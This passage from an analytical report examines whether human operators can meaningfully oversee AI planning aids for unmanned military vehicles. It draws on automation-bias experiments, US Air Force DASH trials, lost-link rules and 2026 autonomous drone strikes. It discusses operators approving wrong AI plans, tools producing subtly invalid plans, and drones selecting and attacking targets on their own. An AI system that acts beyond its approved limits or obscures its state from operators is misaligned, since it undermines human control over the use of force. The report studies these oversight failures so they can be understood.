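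McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had more success with pilots dealing with ice buildup on an aircraft. Pilots who saw a continually updated graph of the aid's confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But as Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out, the low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it, and many did. The same habit would work badly with advice that is right 60% of the time, because an operator would reject three right plans for every two wrong ones.

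Confidence labels are least useful when the aid lacks outside information, because it cannot lower its confidence in response to an order it never received. In the inlet case, the Australian results suggest that a "highly confident" label would make the operator less likely to reject the low pass. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft themselves warn about cases where the aid lacks access to certain information.

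### Reliable aids and their rare mistakes

Operators also learn from experience how far to trust an aid. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people 120 missions each. The aid gave accurate information and the right plan in 65% of missions for about half of the participants, and in 90% for the rest. Both displays in this experiment showed the aid's final score for each vehicle, and the fuller one also showed how the aid had reached it.

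With the fuller display, participants rejected 76% of wrong plans from the less reliable aid and 65% of those from the more reliable one. The fuller display gave no advantage with the more reliable aid, since participants who saw only final scores rejected 67%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the explanation less closely when the aid was usually right. The drop from 76% to 65% was statistically significant in a planned comparison, but the evidence for it is modest because the broader test of whether the effect of reliability depended on the display was not significant.

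The experiment also cannot separate the effect of participants' experience with the aid from the effect of its reputation. The researchers told one group that the aid was "highly reliable" and the other that it was "only reasonably reliable", so participants had a reason to check more or less before they saw any recommendations. Armed forces would face the same problem, because operators learn about a system's record from training and colleagues.

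A more reliable aid can lead to fewer bad missions even if operators miss a larger share of its mistakes. If one aid were wrong in 30 missions out of 100 and operators caught 76% of its mistakes, about seven wrong plans would go ahead. If another were wrong in ten and operators caught 65%, only three or four would. Making an aid worse to keep operators alert would therefore be counterproductive. But estimating the second aid's safety from the first aid's catch rate would be dangerous, because it would make the second aid look safer than it is.

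The same experiment offers evidence about disuse, the rejection of right advice. Among participants who saw only final scores, those with the less reliable aid had a lower hit rate. Someone who has often seen an aid fail and cannot follow its working has little reason to accept its next plan. Among those who saw how the aid had calculated its scores, reliability made no significant difference to the hit rate. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency kept people from disusing an unreliable aid.

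That conclusion needs a qualification, because a hit in this experiment required participants both to accept the right plan and to say correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. Someone who sensibly accepted plan A but overlooked a harmless error was counted as a miss. Part of the improvement with the fuller display may therefore come from participants finding harmless errors more easily rather than accepting more right plans. The 2024 experiment counted a hit whenever participants accepted a right plan, so its rise in hits is stronger evidence that transparency reduces disuse.

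### Why wrong plans get through

Some misuse happens because the task is hard, not because operators defer to the machine. In 20 practice missions without the aid, the students in the 2024 experiment chose the right vehicle 82% to 84% of the time. At the same error rate, they would later have accepted about four of the 25 wrong plans in each block even if they had ignored the aid. They accepted about seven. This rough comparison suggests that the advice accounts for about three of the seven and ordinary mistakes for the rest. The advice could account for more, since the students probably improved after practice, or for less, if the missions with wrong advice were harder than average.

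Participants practiced without the aid. When they used it with the simpler display, they scored about as well as they had in practice, and they did clearly better only with the fuller display.

*Selective checking* could explain the mistakes that do come from the advice. People examine information when they expect it to be worth the effort, and checking seems less worthwhile when a recommendation is usually right. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test. In the study, 142 students completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without one. Some saw only the aid's final scores, some also saw the calculations, and some saw neither. Those who saw scores or calculations also had to say whether this information was accurate.

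Participants were worse at judging the information when a recommendation came with it. The same people did both sets of missions, so a difference in ability cannot explain this. The result fits the idea that seeing an answer discourages people from checking how it was reached. But although participants judged the information better without a recommendation, they chose the right vehicle less often and took longer, and the extra information did not significantly improve their choices.

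If the problem is that people don't bother to use explanations, letting them ask for one might help, because they should be more inclined to read something they chose to see. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this with 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another, using an aid that was right 80% of the time. In some missions, participants chose between a simpler and a fuller display. They chose the fuller one only 39% of the time in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although choosing it caused no delay. Across the two experiments, 33 people never chose it.

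Letting participants choose the display did not improve correct rejections or overall sensitivity compared with giving them either display throughout. Participants asked for the fuller display mainly when a mission looked difficult. In the first experiment, they rated the missions where they wanted it at 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty and the others at 3.9. Asking only in hard cases is a sensible way to save effort when the risk is an arithmetic error, but it would not help much in the inlet. Plan A is much better there on arrival time and picture quality, so the choice looks easy and the operator would not ask for an explanation.

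Another way to prompt checking is to warn people when they trust the aid too much or too little. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received such a warning, which told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The fuller display improved accuracy, but the warning did not, and it did not make the fuller display more useful. Participants may have ignored it, or may have looked again without knowing what to look for, since such a warning doesn't identify which figure or assumption is wrong.

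*Learned trust* explains only some of the results. In the 2023 experiment, participants rated their trust in the more reliable aid at 3.1 out of 5, against 2.3 for the other, and with the fuller display they also missed more of its mistakes. But trust does not easily account for why explanations make people more inclined to agree. Among participants in the 2024 experiment who saw confidence labels, the fuller display had this effect without significantly increasing trust.

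The remaining possibility is that the display itself persuades participants. The Recommender's fuller display looks precise, and its labels and green outlines show participants an assessment of each figure before they have made their own. *The Transparency Paradox* cites research by Bansal and colleagues (2020) in which explanations led people to accept an AI's recommendations whether or not they were correct, without improving their decisions.

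Persuasion alone cannot explain the results in the vehicle task. If the explanation in the invented case had only made the operator readier to agree, d′ would have stayed at 1.29, and raising hits to 92% would have lowered correct rejections from 60% to about 45%. In the pooled Australian experiments, hits rose and correct rejections stayed level, so people must have learned something useful from the fuller display. Most likely, the bar graphs helped them recognise sound advice, while the recommendation, the labels and the outlines made them readier to agree. An experiment could test this by removing the verdicts and keeping the calculations beside the recommendation.

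None of these experiments recorded where participants looked, so the results can't distinguish someone who never checked the rain symbol from someone who saw it was missing but didn't understand why that mattered. Faster decisions don't show that people checked carefully either, since a clear graph can speed up both careful checking and careless agreement. Gegoff and colleagues recommend tracking eye movements, or covering the information so that people have to uncover each item to read it.

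The participants were again mostly students. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 studies of transparency and found that only four had used experts in the task. In one of these, by Skraaning and Jamieson, licensed nuclear operators detected more faults when displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components. But when separate displays showed the activities of an automated agent running the whole plant, operators noticed fewer deviations and did less checking of their own. Running a reactor differs from approving a plan, but the result suggests that even trained, licensed operators can miss more problems when a display shows them what the automation is doing.

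### When better overall accuracy is enough

A designer could fairly reply that the fuller display is still an improvement. In the invented case, operators approve five more right plans and no more wrong ones, so nobody is worse off. This reply is sound when operators reject as many wrong plans as before. It is also sound when they reject slightly fewer, if the two kinds of mistake are about equally serious. For example, if the only question is whether an aircraft or a ground vehicle should photograph an empty road, either mistake wastes some fuel and a few minutes, so the total number of correct decisions is a reasonable measure.

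The reply is weaker when a display leads operators to accept more right plans but reject fewer wrong ones. If an explanation leads the operator to accept five more right plans in 100 missions, but also one more wrong plan, the number of correct decisions rises by four. The force is still worse off if accepting a wrong plan does more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, and in the inlet the ratio is probably far higher.

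Overall accuracy also becomes less informative as the aid improves. If an aid is right 99 times in 100, raising hits from 85% to 92% adds about seven correct decisions per 100 missions. Raising correct rejections from 60% to 100%, so that the operator catches every mistake the aid makes, adds only 0.4. A team that chose displays by overall accuracy would put almost all its effort into getting operators to accept right plans.

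The formula for the best bias leads to the same problem. With an aid that is right 99% of the time and a d′ of 1.66, an operator would maximise correct decisions by setting c at about −2.8. That operator would accept nearly every right plan but also about 97% of the wrong ones, making the human check almost worthless for stopping errors.

Costs can be added to the formula:

c* = ln[(share of wrong plans × cost of accepting one) ÷ (share of right plans × cost of rejecting one)] ÷ d′

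If accepting a wrong plan is 99 times as bad as rejecting a right one, that difference offsets the rarity of wrong plans, and the optimal criterion c* is zero. The operator would then reject about 80% of the wrong plans and about 20% of the right ones. In 1,000 missions with ten wrong plans, the operator would reject eight of those ten, along with about 200 right plans.

Few commanders would accept 200 needless rejections, and even fewer would accept an operator who approves almost every mistaken plan. Telling operators to be more suspicious would reduce the missed mistakes but add needless rejections. To reduce both, operators need either to get better at telling good plans from bad ones when a mistake would be grave, or to have a safeguard that works even when they miss the mistake. For the inlet, the interface could display the secrecy order next to any plan that sends a vehicle near the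 boat, or staff could enter the order as a hard constraint so that the low pass never appears as an option.

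## Checking plans that are produced faster than people can read them

Participants in the experiments so far chose from at most eight courses of action, and usually only two. Planning software can now produce hundreds for a single problem. Since April 2025, the US Air Force has tested such software in two-week trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies write tools for one small part of battle management, and battle managers, who direct aircraft, sensors and weapons from a control room, use them in a simulated fight. The trials cover battle planning in general rather than teams of unmanned vehicles.

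### The 2025 trials

For DASH-1, in April 2025, four companies and a team of military programmers built tools to help American and Canadian battle managers work out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. The battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an article from the Air Force's public affairs staff, reports that decisions took a seventh of the time with the tools. It also reports that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Practice may explain some of the gain in speed, because everyone used the tools second. If the error rate was the same, the software also produced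 about three times as many wrong solutions.

The DASH-2 trial in July 2025 involved choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Six companies and a military team took part. As each order arrived, the software ranked suitable weapons, often with reasons. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced 10 in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

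By General Claude's figures, the software produces a set of plans 120 times faster, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, put the gain at 16 times. The Air Force has not explained the difference.

Official statements about accuracy also differ in tone. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley said the software was as accurate as people. A few days after that article appeared, General Claude told reporters that some of the software's plans were not viable and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. The errors were subtle. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that called for a weapon with an infrared sensor but did not account for cloud.

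Both statements can be true, because people also produce plans that don't work. The Air Force released an error rate for only one company, whose recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. At that rate, ten plans include about three invalid ones on average, while three plans include about one. Software that is as accurate as people but produces more plans therefore gives them more invalid ones to find.

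The cloud example could reflect missing outside information or a miscalculation. The DASH simulations could not fully include weather, so people announced its effects instead, a practice called white carding. The Air Force has not said publicly whether the software received this information.

Some battle managers would also have struggled to catch such errors. The simulation included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, one sergeant said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He valued the software because it could suggest options he would not have thought of, but those are also the options he would find hardest to check.

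In DASH-3, held in September 2025, the software had to produce fuller courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid", while the tools took less than a minute and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

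The 97% figure is for the best tool, and the Air Force has not published an average or a figure for any other tool. Ohlund gave several more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One junior participant had two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages on the commander's intent and the performance of different weapons, but the people forgot parts of it.

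The company with the best tool had converted the whole briefing into a form its software could use. On a real mission, someone would have to do that for each new order, and could leave something out. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

People again supplied the weather by hand in DASH-3, so the 97% is weak evidence that the software had overcome the problem General Claude described. The Air Force has not published who judged the plans, what criteria they used, whether the judges knew which plans came from software, or how many plans there were. A score of 97% could mean one wrong plan in about 30 or 90 wrong plans in 3,000. The published results also omit how often battle managers accepted a wrong plan or rejected a right one, so they measure the quality of the plans but not of human oversight.

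### The 2026 trials

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three tasks from 2025 in a larger trial called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second chose the weapons or other means, and a third added the supporting forces. The tools came from different companies and exchanged data through software from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

Chaining tools lets errors accumulate. If three chained tools were each right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent and uncorrected, the final plan would be right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

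Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain who said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task without the software, and completed five or six in the same time with it. That leaves roughly ten minutes per task, including any time spent checking. The organisers asked participants to look for faults in the software's logic and report them to nearby developers. This is a good way to improve a tool, but people looking for faults will probably find more than a busy crew would. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the team was still analysing the data, and no figures for validity have followed.

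Another DASH trial took place in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. The rules of engagement changed during the scenario, which can turn a valid plan into a forbidden one while someone is reading it. Software measured performance in each run and immediately showed the results to participants and developers. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, includes no accuracy figures. Ohlund wants future trials to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be more realistic but would make it harder to determine what share of the plans was valid.

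### How far the results apply to unmanned teams

Choosing a weapon for a target is similar to choosing a vehicle for a task, and cloud can block the view of an infrared camera on an unmanned aircraft as easily as that of an infrared sensor on a missile. The same kinds of mistake are therefore likely in both settings. The percentages transfer less well because they depend on the problems, the data preparation and the participants. An operator defending a familiar base with prepared plays has a narrower problem, which both the operator and the software might handle better.

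Fewer people may also be able to stop a wrong plan when the vehicles are unmanned. Ohlund describes battle managers as staff who package options for a commander, and in the Air Force's scheme, producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If the plan involves a crewed aircraft, the pilot may object to attacking through cloud with the wrong weapon. In IMPACT, the control station with prepared plays, the vehicles set off once the operator confirms, with nobody aboard to object.

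### How long it takes to check everything

At the DASH-2 figure of 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, a tool produces 300 solutions per problem. If a person needs one minute to check each solution, checking all 300 takes five hours. If 70% are valid, 90 are invalid. These calculations are illustrative because the Air Force has not published how long a proper check takes or whether the tool with 70% validity was one of those that produced 6,000 solutions.

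| Plans for one problem | Share valid | Wrong plans | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 70% | 3 | 10 minutes |
| **300** | 70% | 90 | 5 hours |
| **300** | 90% | 30 | 5 hours |
| **300** | 97% | 9 | 5 hours |

Better software reduces the number of wrong plans but not the reading time. For all 20 problems, a full check would take 100 hours for every hour the software runs.

A defender of the software could reasonably argue that nobody needs to read 300 plans, because the commander will carry out only one. A battle manager with 20 problems in an hour has three minutes for each, enough to read three plans. If each plan independently has a 70% chance of being valid, the chance that all three are invalid is less than 3%.

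Errors in software tend to share a cause. One change to the algorithm would have raised the share of that company's plans that were valid from about 70% to more than 90%, so a single fault caused roughly two-thirds of its wrong plans. On a cloudy day, a tool that ignores cloud could get all three plans wrong.

Reading only the top-ranked plans could make this worse. A plan that ignores cloud can use a cheaper weapon or leave out a supporting aircraft, so it may score better than one that accounts for cloud. If so, the wrong plans would gather at the top of the list. The Air Force has not published the share of valid plans at each rank, which would be more useful to a battle manager than the average for the whole list.

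### Time pressure and high stakes

People under pressure will probably spend less than a minute on each plan. Tatasciore and Loft gave participants in the Australian two-vehicle task either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the software's advice. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. The fuller display improved accuracy, but it did not offset the effect of the shorter time limit.

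The shorter limit of 12 seconds was close to the average time for a correct decision in the group's 2024 experiment, which was about 11 or 12 seconds. It probably did the most harm on the harder missions, where people would have taken longer. Even at 12 seconds each, checking 300 plans would take an hour, and a course of action for a whole battle is much more complicated than a choice between two vehicles.

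High stakes can make people check more carefully. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants also chose unmanned vehicles with the help of imperfect advice, and financial incentives made some decisions riskier than others. Participants could pay to check the advice with a calculator. On high-risk missions, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, but also reported a higher workload.

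A more transparent display made participants check less, without making their decisions more accurate. Loft and colleagues treat the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved effort. That is reasonable if the display contains everything the calculator would reveal, but if it leaves out something that matters, people may skip the check that would have exposed it.

The effect of high stakes is not well established. In their first experiment on letting people choose a display, Tatasciore and colleagues used a similar payment scheme and found that risk had no effect on accuracy. Participants asked for the fuller display in 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that was not significant. The results may differ because the calculator in the earlier experiment gave worried participants a definite way to test the advice, whereas the fuller display gave them more to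 read, but no experiment has compared the two. Both experiments also represented high stakes by the possible loss of part of a small bonus, which is a poor substitute for the risk of losing a crew.

### Ways to reduce the work

*Showing fewer options* saves the most reading time. Behymer and colleagues found that people did worse with one course of action on the screen than with four or eight, so four may be a reasonable number. Reading four takes four minutes instead of five hours. The software should choose four that differ in important ways, such as the vehicle, the route or the sensor, because four versions of the same plan are likely to share the same mistake. But the software may discard the one plan that fits something only the operator knows, so the operator needs a way to ask for others if all four are unsuitable.

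*Automatic constraint checks* can cover all 300 plans in moments. A rule against using infrared weapons in cloud would remove every plan with that fault. If 60 of the 90 wrong plans have it, 240 plans remain, of which 30 are wrong, so the share of wrong plans falls from 30% to 12.5%. But someone has to think of the rule beforehand, and the program needs current weather data. A check could enforce the secrecy order in the inlet only after someone had entered it.

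*Checking by sample* means reading a few plans chosen at random. If 90 of the 300 plans are wrong, a sample of ten has about a 97% chance of including at least one wrong plan. If only nine are wrong, the chance falls to about 27%. To have a 95% chance of finding one, a battle manager would have to read 84 plans, which would take nearly an hour and a half.

Sampling can therefore reveal quickly that a tool is seriously faulty, but it takes longer to establish that a tool is good. A sample with no errors also provides little assurance about the particular plan the commander wants to use. Sampling is probably most useful in testing and between missions, when a team has time to find and correct the cause of an error.

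*A second independent planner* could test each plan against its own model of the mission. It should look for reasons the plan would fail, not just compare it with the plan it would have produced, because two good planners may produce different valid plans. If it caught 80% of the first planner's mistakes, 18 of the 90 wrong plans would remain. But if 30 of the 90 were wrong because of a fact missing from both planners, the second planner could catch only 80% of the other 60, and 42 wrong plans would remain.

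The Air Force could try using one company's tool to check another's, since several companies build tools for the same task and MASH showed that these tools can exchange data. It has not reported doing so. The companies in DASH-3 also worked from the same briefing, so a gap in it could have misled all of them.

The four remedies can work together. Software could remove plans that break known constraints and have a second planner test the rest, so that the operator reads only a few that differ. For high-risk plans, the operator could have more time and a quick way to test a doubtful figure. People could then concentrate on information that neither program has, such as the order about the boarding party. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, and it could fail if operators assumed that plans that had passed two automatic checks didn't need a human check.

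### The September 2026 hearing

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified at a hearing on military AI and human rights held by the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026. She said that an approval button alone doesn't demonstrate control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). She questioned whether one person supervising several AI systems can recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it causes harm. In many situations, she argued, that person lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

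The US military has said it wants to act faster. One goal of its 2023 strategy for adopting AI is fast "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and the Pentagon's 2026 strategy calls for redesigning military work around AI. A Pentagon directive also requires that weapon systems allow people to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

Mysyshyn testified that AI has cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes and that human approval often provides little control. The DASH trials support the concern about speed, but they cannot settle whether approval works as a control because the Air Force has not published how many wrong plans its battle managers approved.

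## Approval, lost contact and changes during the mission

An approval button gives operators control only when they have time to use it and the vehicles can receive their answer. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the vehicles will do if no answer arrives.

### Consent, veto and limits set beforehand

Under a consent rule, the software carries out a plan only after the operator accepts it, as in IMPACT. Under a veto rule, the software announces a plan and carries it out unless the operator objects within a set time, such as 30 seconds. With pre-approved limits, a person decides before the mission what the software may do alone. For example, it may change routes as long as the vehicles stay out of a closed area, but it must request approval for anything else.

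| | Operator doesn't answer | Operator is overloaded | Link is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consent** | The plan never starts | Good plans wait in a queue | Approval can't reach the vehicle |
| **Veto** | The plan starts when time runs out | Wrong plans start unread | A plan made on board starts and nobody can stop it |
| **Pre-approved limits** | The plan starts if it is within the limits | The operator handles only the exceptions | The vehicle carries on, even if events have made the limits wrong |

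When an operator doesn't respond, a plan does not start under a consent rule but goes ahead under a veto rule, although a busy operator may have intended neither. In the IMPACT experiment, the two operators who called plays by voice left them unconfirmed while they worked on other things. A veto rule would have started those plays on time, including any that were wrong.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), gives arguments for and against having automation ask for the pilot's consent before it acts. Asking keeps the pilot in charge, but each request takes attention when the pilot may have little to spare. Automation that acts alone avoids these requests and can protect the crew if the pilot is inattentive or incapacitated, but the pilot may then have to work out what has changed.

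A veto is safer if the countdown begins only when the plan appears on the operator's screen and stops if the link drops. Otherwise, the software could treat a lost radio signal as agreement. Even with that safeguard, it makes sense to choose between a veto and consent based on how easily the action can be undone. If the quadcopter moves to a worse observation point, it can move back, but secrecy can't be restored once the fishing boat's crew has heard a low-flying aircraft, so the low pass should need consent. Separate military policies govern the release of weapons.

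Pre-approved limits keep the operator's workload down and work without a link, but they reflect only what people thought of beforehand. If an operator sets the limits at nine o'clock and the order about the boarding party arrives at ten, the limits still allow the low pass until someone changes them.

### Monitoring and repairing a plan

Software detects that a plan is failing by comparing the vehicles' actual progress with their planned progress. Suppose a ground vehicle has to drive 6 km to a beach within 12 minutes, and the plan assumes a speed of 10 metres per second. After four minutes it should have covered 2.4 km, but it has covered only 1.8 km, an average of 7.5 metres per second. At that speed, the remaining 4.2 km will take 9 minutes and 20 seconds, so the vehicle will arrive 80 seconds late. The software can warn the operator eight minutes before the deadline.

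*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes a monitor in IMPACT that alerts the operator if a vehicle won't arrive on time. A vehicle's progress is easier to monitor than whether the plan's assumptions still hold. If a fishing boat leaves an inlet, a quadcopter sent to watch it can still arrive on time and find the boat gone. The software can detect this problem only if the plan records the assumption that the boat is still there and a sensor can check it.

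The operator also has to see which task a failing vehicle was being used for. Frost and colleagues redesigned IMPACT's task manager, a window that lists the operator's tasks by priority, after a study in which 12 people worked with a human teammate and 12 with an autonomous one. Participants rated the original window's look and feel at 4.38 out of 5, but they had to open a second window to check a task's progress. The new version puts a bar under each task and shades a section of it as the team completes each step. Each task also shares a colour with the plays called for it, so an operator who sees a play fail can find the task it belonged to. Frost and colleagues had not yet tested the new version. A fully shaded bar also wouldn't show whether the completed steps still served the mission.

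When the software finds a problem, it can alert the operator, propose a repair, or make the repair itself. An alert leaves the operator to find the solution. A proposal saves time, but an operator who accepts it may learn less about the situation. *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* (Roth and Schulte, 2022) examines this trade-off in an experiment with ten military helicopter pilots. Each pilot flew six simulated transport missions with three unmanned aircraft. During each mission, other units asked to borrow an aircraft, and the pilot had to fit the request into the existing plan.

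| | Pilot plans alone | Software offers alternatives | Software proposes one plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Response time** | 25.2 s | 17.9 s | 16.7 s |
| **Workload, from 0 to 6** | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| **Error in recalling aircraft positions** | 1.91 | 1.86 | 2.39 |

When given a single proposal, pilots answered fastest and reported the lowest workload, but were worst at marking the aircraft's positions on a blank map. They also drew larger areas of uncertainty around each position, so they seem to have known they had lost track. With only ten pilots, none of these differences was statistically significant. The pattern is plausible, though, because someone who works out a plan has to think about where every aircraft is.

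Roth and Schulte also considered what the software should do after a pilot rejects its proposal. The pilot probably dislikes something about the plan, so a nearly identical alternative is likely to have the same fault. Their design can instead offer the best plan for each of the three aircraft. Switching aircraft may avoid a problem that the pilot knows about but the software cannot represent. They did not test this option in the experiment.

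### One failure from start to finish

Suppose the operator in the inlet mission has approved plan B, in which the quadcopter watches the fishing boat from out of earshot while the patrol boat heads up the coast to a waiting point, ready to block an escape when the boarding party arrives. The patrol boat's route runs through a channel east of a small island. A western channel would take four minutes longer.

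Six minutes into the mission, a motor fails and the quadcopter falls into the sea. Its position reports stop, and the monitoring software detects that no vehicle is watching the fishing boat. The planning aid proposes that the patrol boat take over with its own camera. Before the operator can answer, an intelligence report places a lookout above the eastern channel. The operator marks that channel as closed, and the aid changes the route to the western one. The operator reads the new plan, but the link to the patrol boat fails two seconds before they click to confirm it.

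The control station now has a good plan, but the patrol boat still has the old one. The software on board has no information about the lookout, the closed channel or the lost quadcopter. The boat's next action depends on a lost-link rule that someone chose before the mission.

| Rule | What the patrol boat does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Return** | Turns back to base | Nobody watches the fishing boat or blocks its escape, and the way back may no longer be safe |
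| **Hold** | Stops behind the island and waits | The boat misses the boarding operation, runs low on fuel, or is in a place where someone finds it |
| **Continue** | Enters the eastern channel | The lookout sees it and warns the crew |

Holding is probably best here, but only because the boat can stop and the island hides it. A propeller aircraft would have to circle, and the fishing boat's crew might hear it. If the link had failed five minutes into the mission, before anything had changed, continuing would have been best, because the boat would have reached its waiting point as planned.

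The boat can't tell these cases apart, so whoever writes the rule has to estimate how likely the plan is to have gone wrong since the last contact. Let q be that probability, L the harm from continuing with a wrong plan, and D the harm from holding when the plan was still right. If holding does no harm when the plan is wrong, continuing is the better choice as long as:

q < D ÷ (D + L)

If alerting the crew would be nine times as bad as missing the boarding operation, the boat should continue only while q is below 10%. If the chance of a serious change is about 2% a minute, q reaches 10% after about five minutes. A sensible rule might be to continue for five minutes and then hold. These numbers are invented, and a real staff would have to guess its own, but the calculation shows why a single rule for a whole mission is crude.

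Allowing the boat to choose its own route within limits would not have solved the problem. Its software would still have selected the eastern channel because the boat never received news of the closure. Onboard repair works for changes that a vehicle can detect itself, such as a blocked channel or a failing engine. To handle a fact known only at the station, the vehicle needs either a link or a cautious rule.

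Vehicles that can still communicate with each other could reassign tasks, as in the auction system that Cummings and colleagues built. But if the lost link splits the team in two, both halves may send a vehicle to the same task, or each may assume the other has sent one.

Restored contact can also cause problems. If the station automatically resends the operator's approval after twenty minutes, the patrol boat might set off on a plan that is out of date again. Approvals should therefore expire, and the boat should report its position and condition before it accepts new instructions.

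### Preventing "false assumptions of control"

The operator's screen could add to the danger in the patrol boat's case. If the planned route changes from dashed to solid when the operator clicks, the screen will show an approved route through the western channel while the boat enters the eastern one. The operator might then tell the boarding party that the boat is out of the lookout's sight.

The Pentagon's guidance to companies in the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator competition requires the software to work "under intermittent connectivity", according to Breaking Defense. Enemy jamming or natural obstacles may leave the software unable to reach a person. It must also give operators "realistic representations of communications availability and autonomous behavior, preventing false assumptions of control".

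The quoted wording sets a goal and leaves the design to the companies. For the patrol boat, a display could distinguish between orders the station has sent, orders the boat has received and orders it is carrying out. It could show the time of last contact, the lost-link rule in force and when the boat will move to its next action. It could also replace the boat's exact position with a circle that grows with time. After 90 seconds without contact, a boat that can travel at 10 metres per second could be anywhere within 900 metres of its last reported position.

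Lieutenant General Donovan, who directs the group behind the competition, set a stricter standard in DIU's announcement, saying that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". No display can guarantee this once contact is lost. An operator can know the last approved plan and the rules on board, and can predict what the vehicle is probably doing. This prediction becomes less reliable as the software gets more freedom to replan, so a vehicle that follows a simple rule may be easier to supervise than one that computes a more sophisticated plan.

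Conditional orders fall between the two. The sample command is to hold position unless a threat crosses a named line. An operator who had lost contact with the vehicles would know what should make them move, but not whether their sensors had reported a threat.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

Shield AI, a US company, says its Hivemind software has replanned a mission in the air without human help. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) retells the company's account of a test in Oklahoma. The team loaded a general plan before take-off. When new information arrived during the flight, Hivemind recalculated flight paths, changed the aircraft's courses and reassigned targets among them.

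Besides allowing this freedom, the test tried to keep the drones in contact with the ground station. One aircraft, a V-BAT, flew high and relayed signals between the station and faster Hornet attack drones. The company says the V-BAT could pass on updated tasks even when jamming blocked the direct signal from the ground. A relay helps the operator retain the ability to step in, but losing the relay aircraft could cut off the whole team at once. A successful demonstration is evidence that the software can reassign targets, but it does not show how often the software would reassign them wrongly.

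*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, November 2026) reported that Hivemind had also flown a formation of the unmanned aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to accompany its fighters, and that the aircraft carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. This is a harder test of coordination, but good coordination doesn't settle who should approve a new plan.

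In a Swedish test in January 2026, people defined a small drone's mission, set its limits and pressed the start button. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) describes how the drone, using software from the company Scaleout, then found several objects on a snowy range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and dropped an explosive on it. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human.

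A standby pilot was ready to step in but did not need to, and the link worked throughout. The test therefore supports Scaleout's claim that the drone can choose and attack a target without instructions from the ground, but it does not show what would happen if the link were lost. Like any pre-approved limit, a map drawn beforehand does not account for later changes. If an ambulance drives into the permitted area after take-off, the map still permits an attack there, and only the drone's recognition software or a person with a working link can prevent one.

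Accounts of a test can conflict over who chose the targets, which makes human control hard to judge. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video of its first Swarm Forge experiment, in which a lead drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks. The narrator said the lead drone would identify what to hit. But Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. The narrator may have been describing a future version.

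### Voluntary and forced handover

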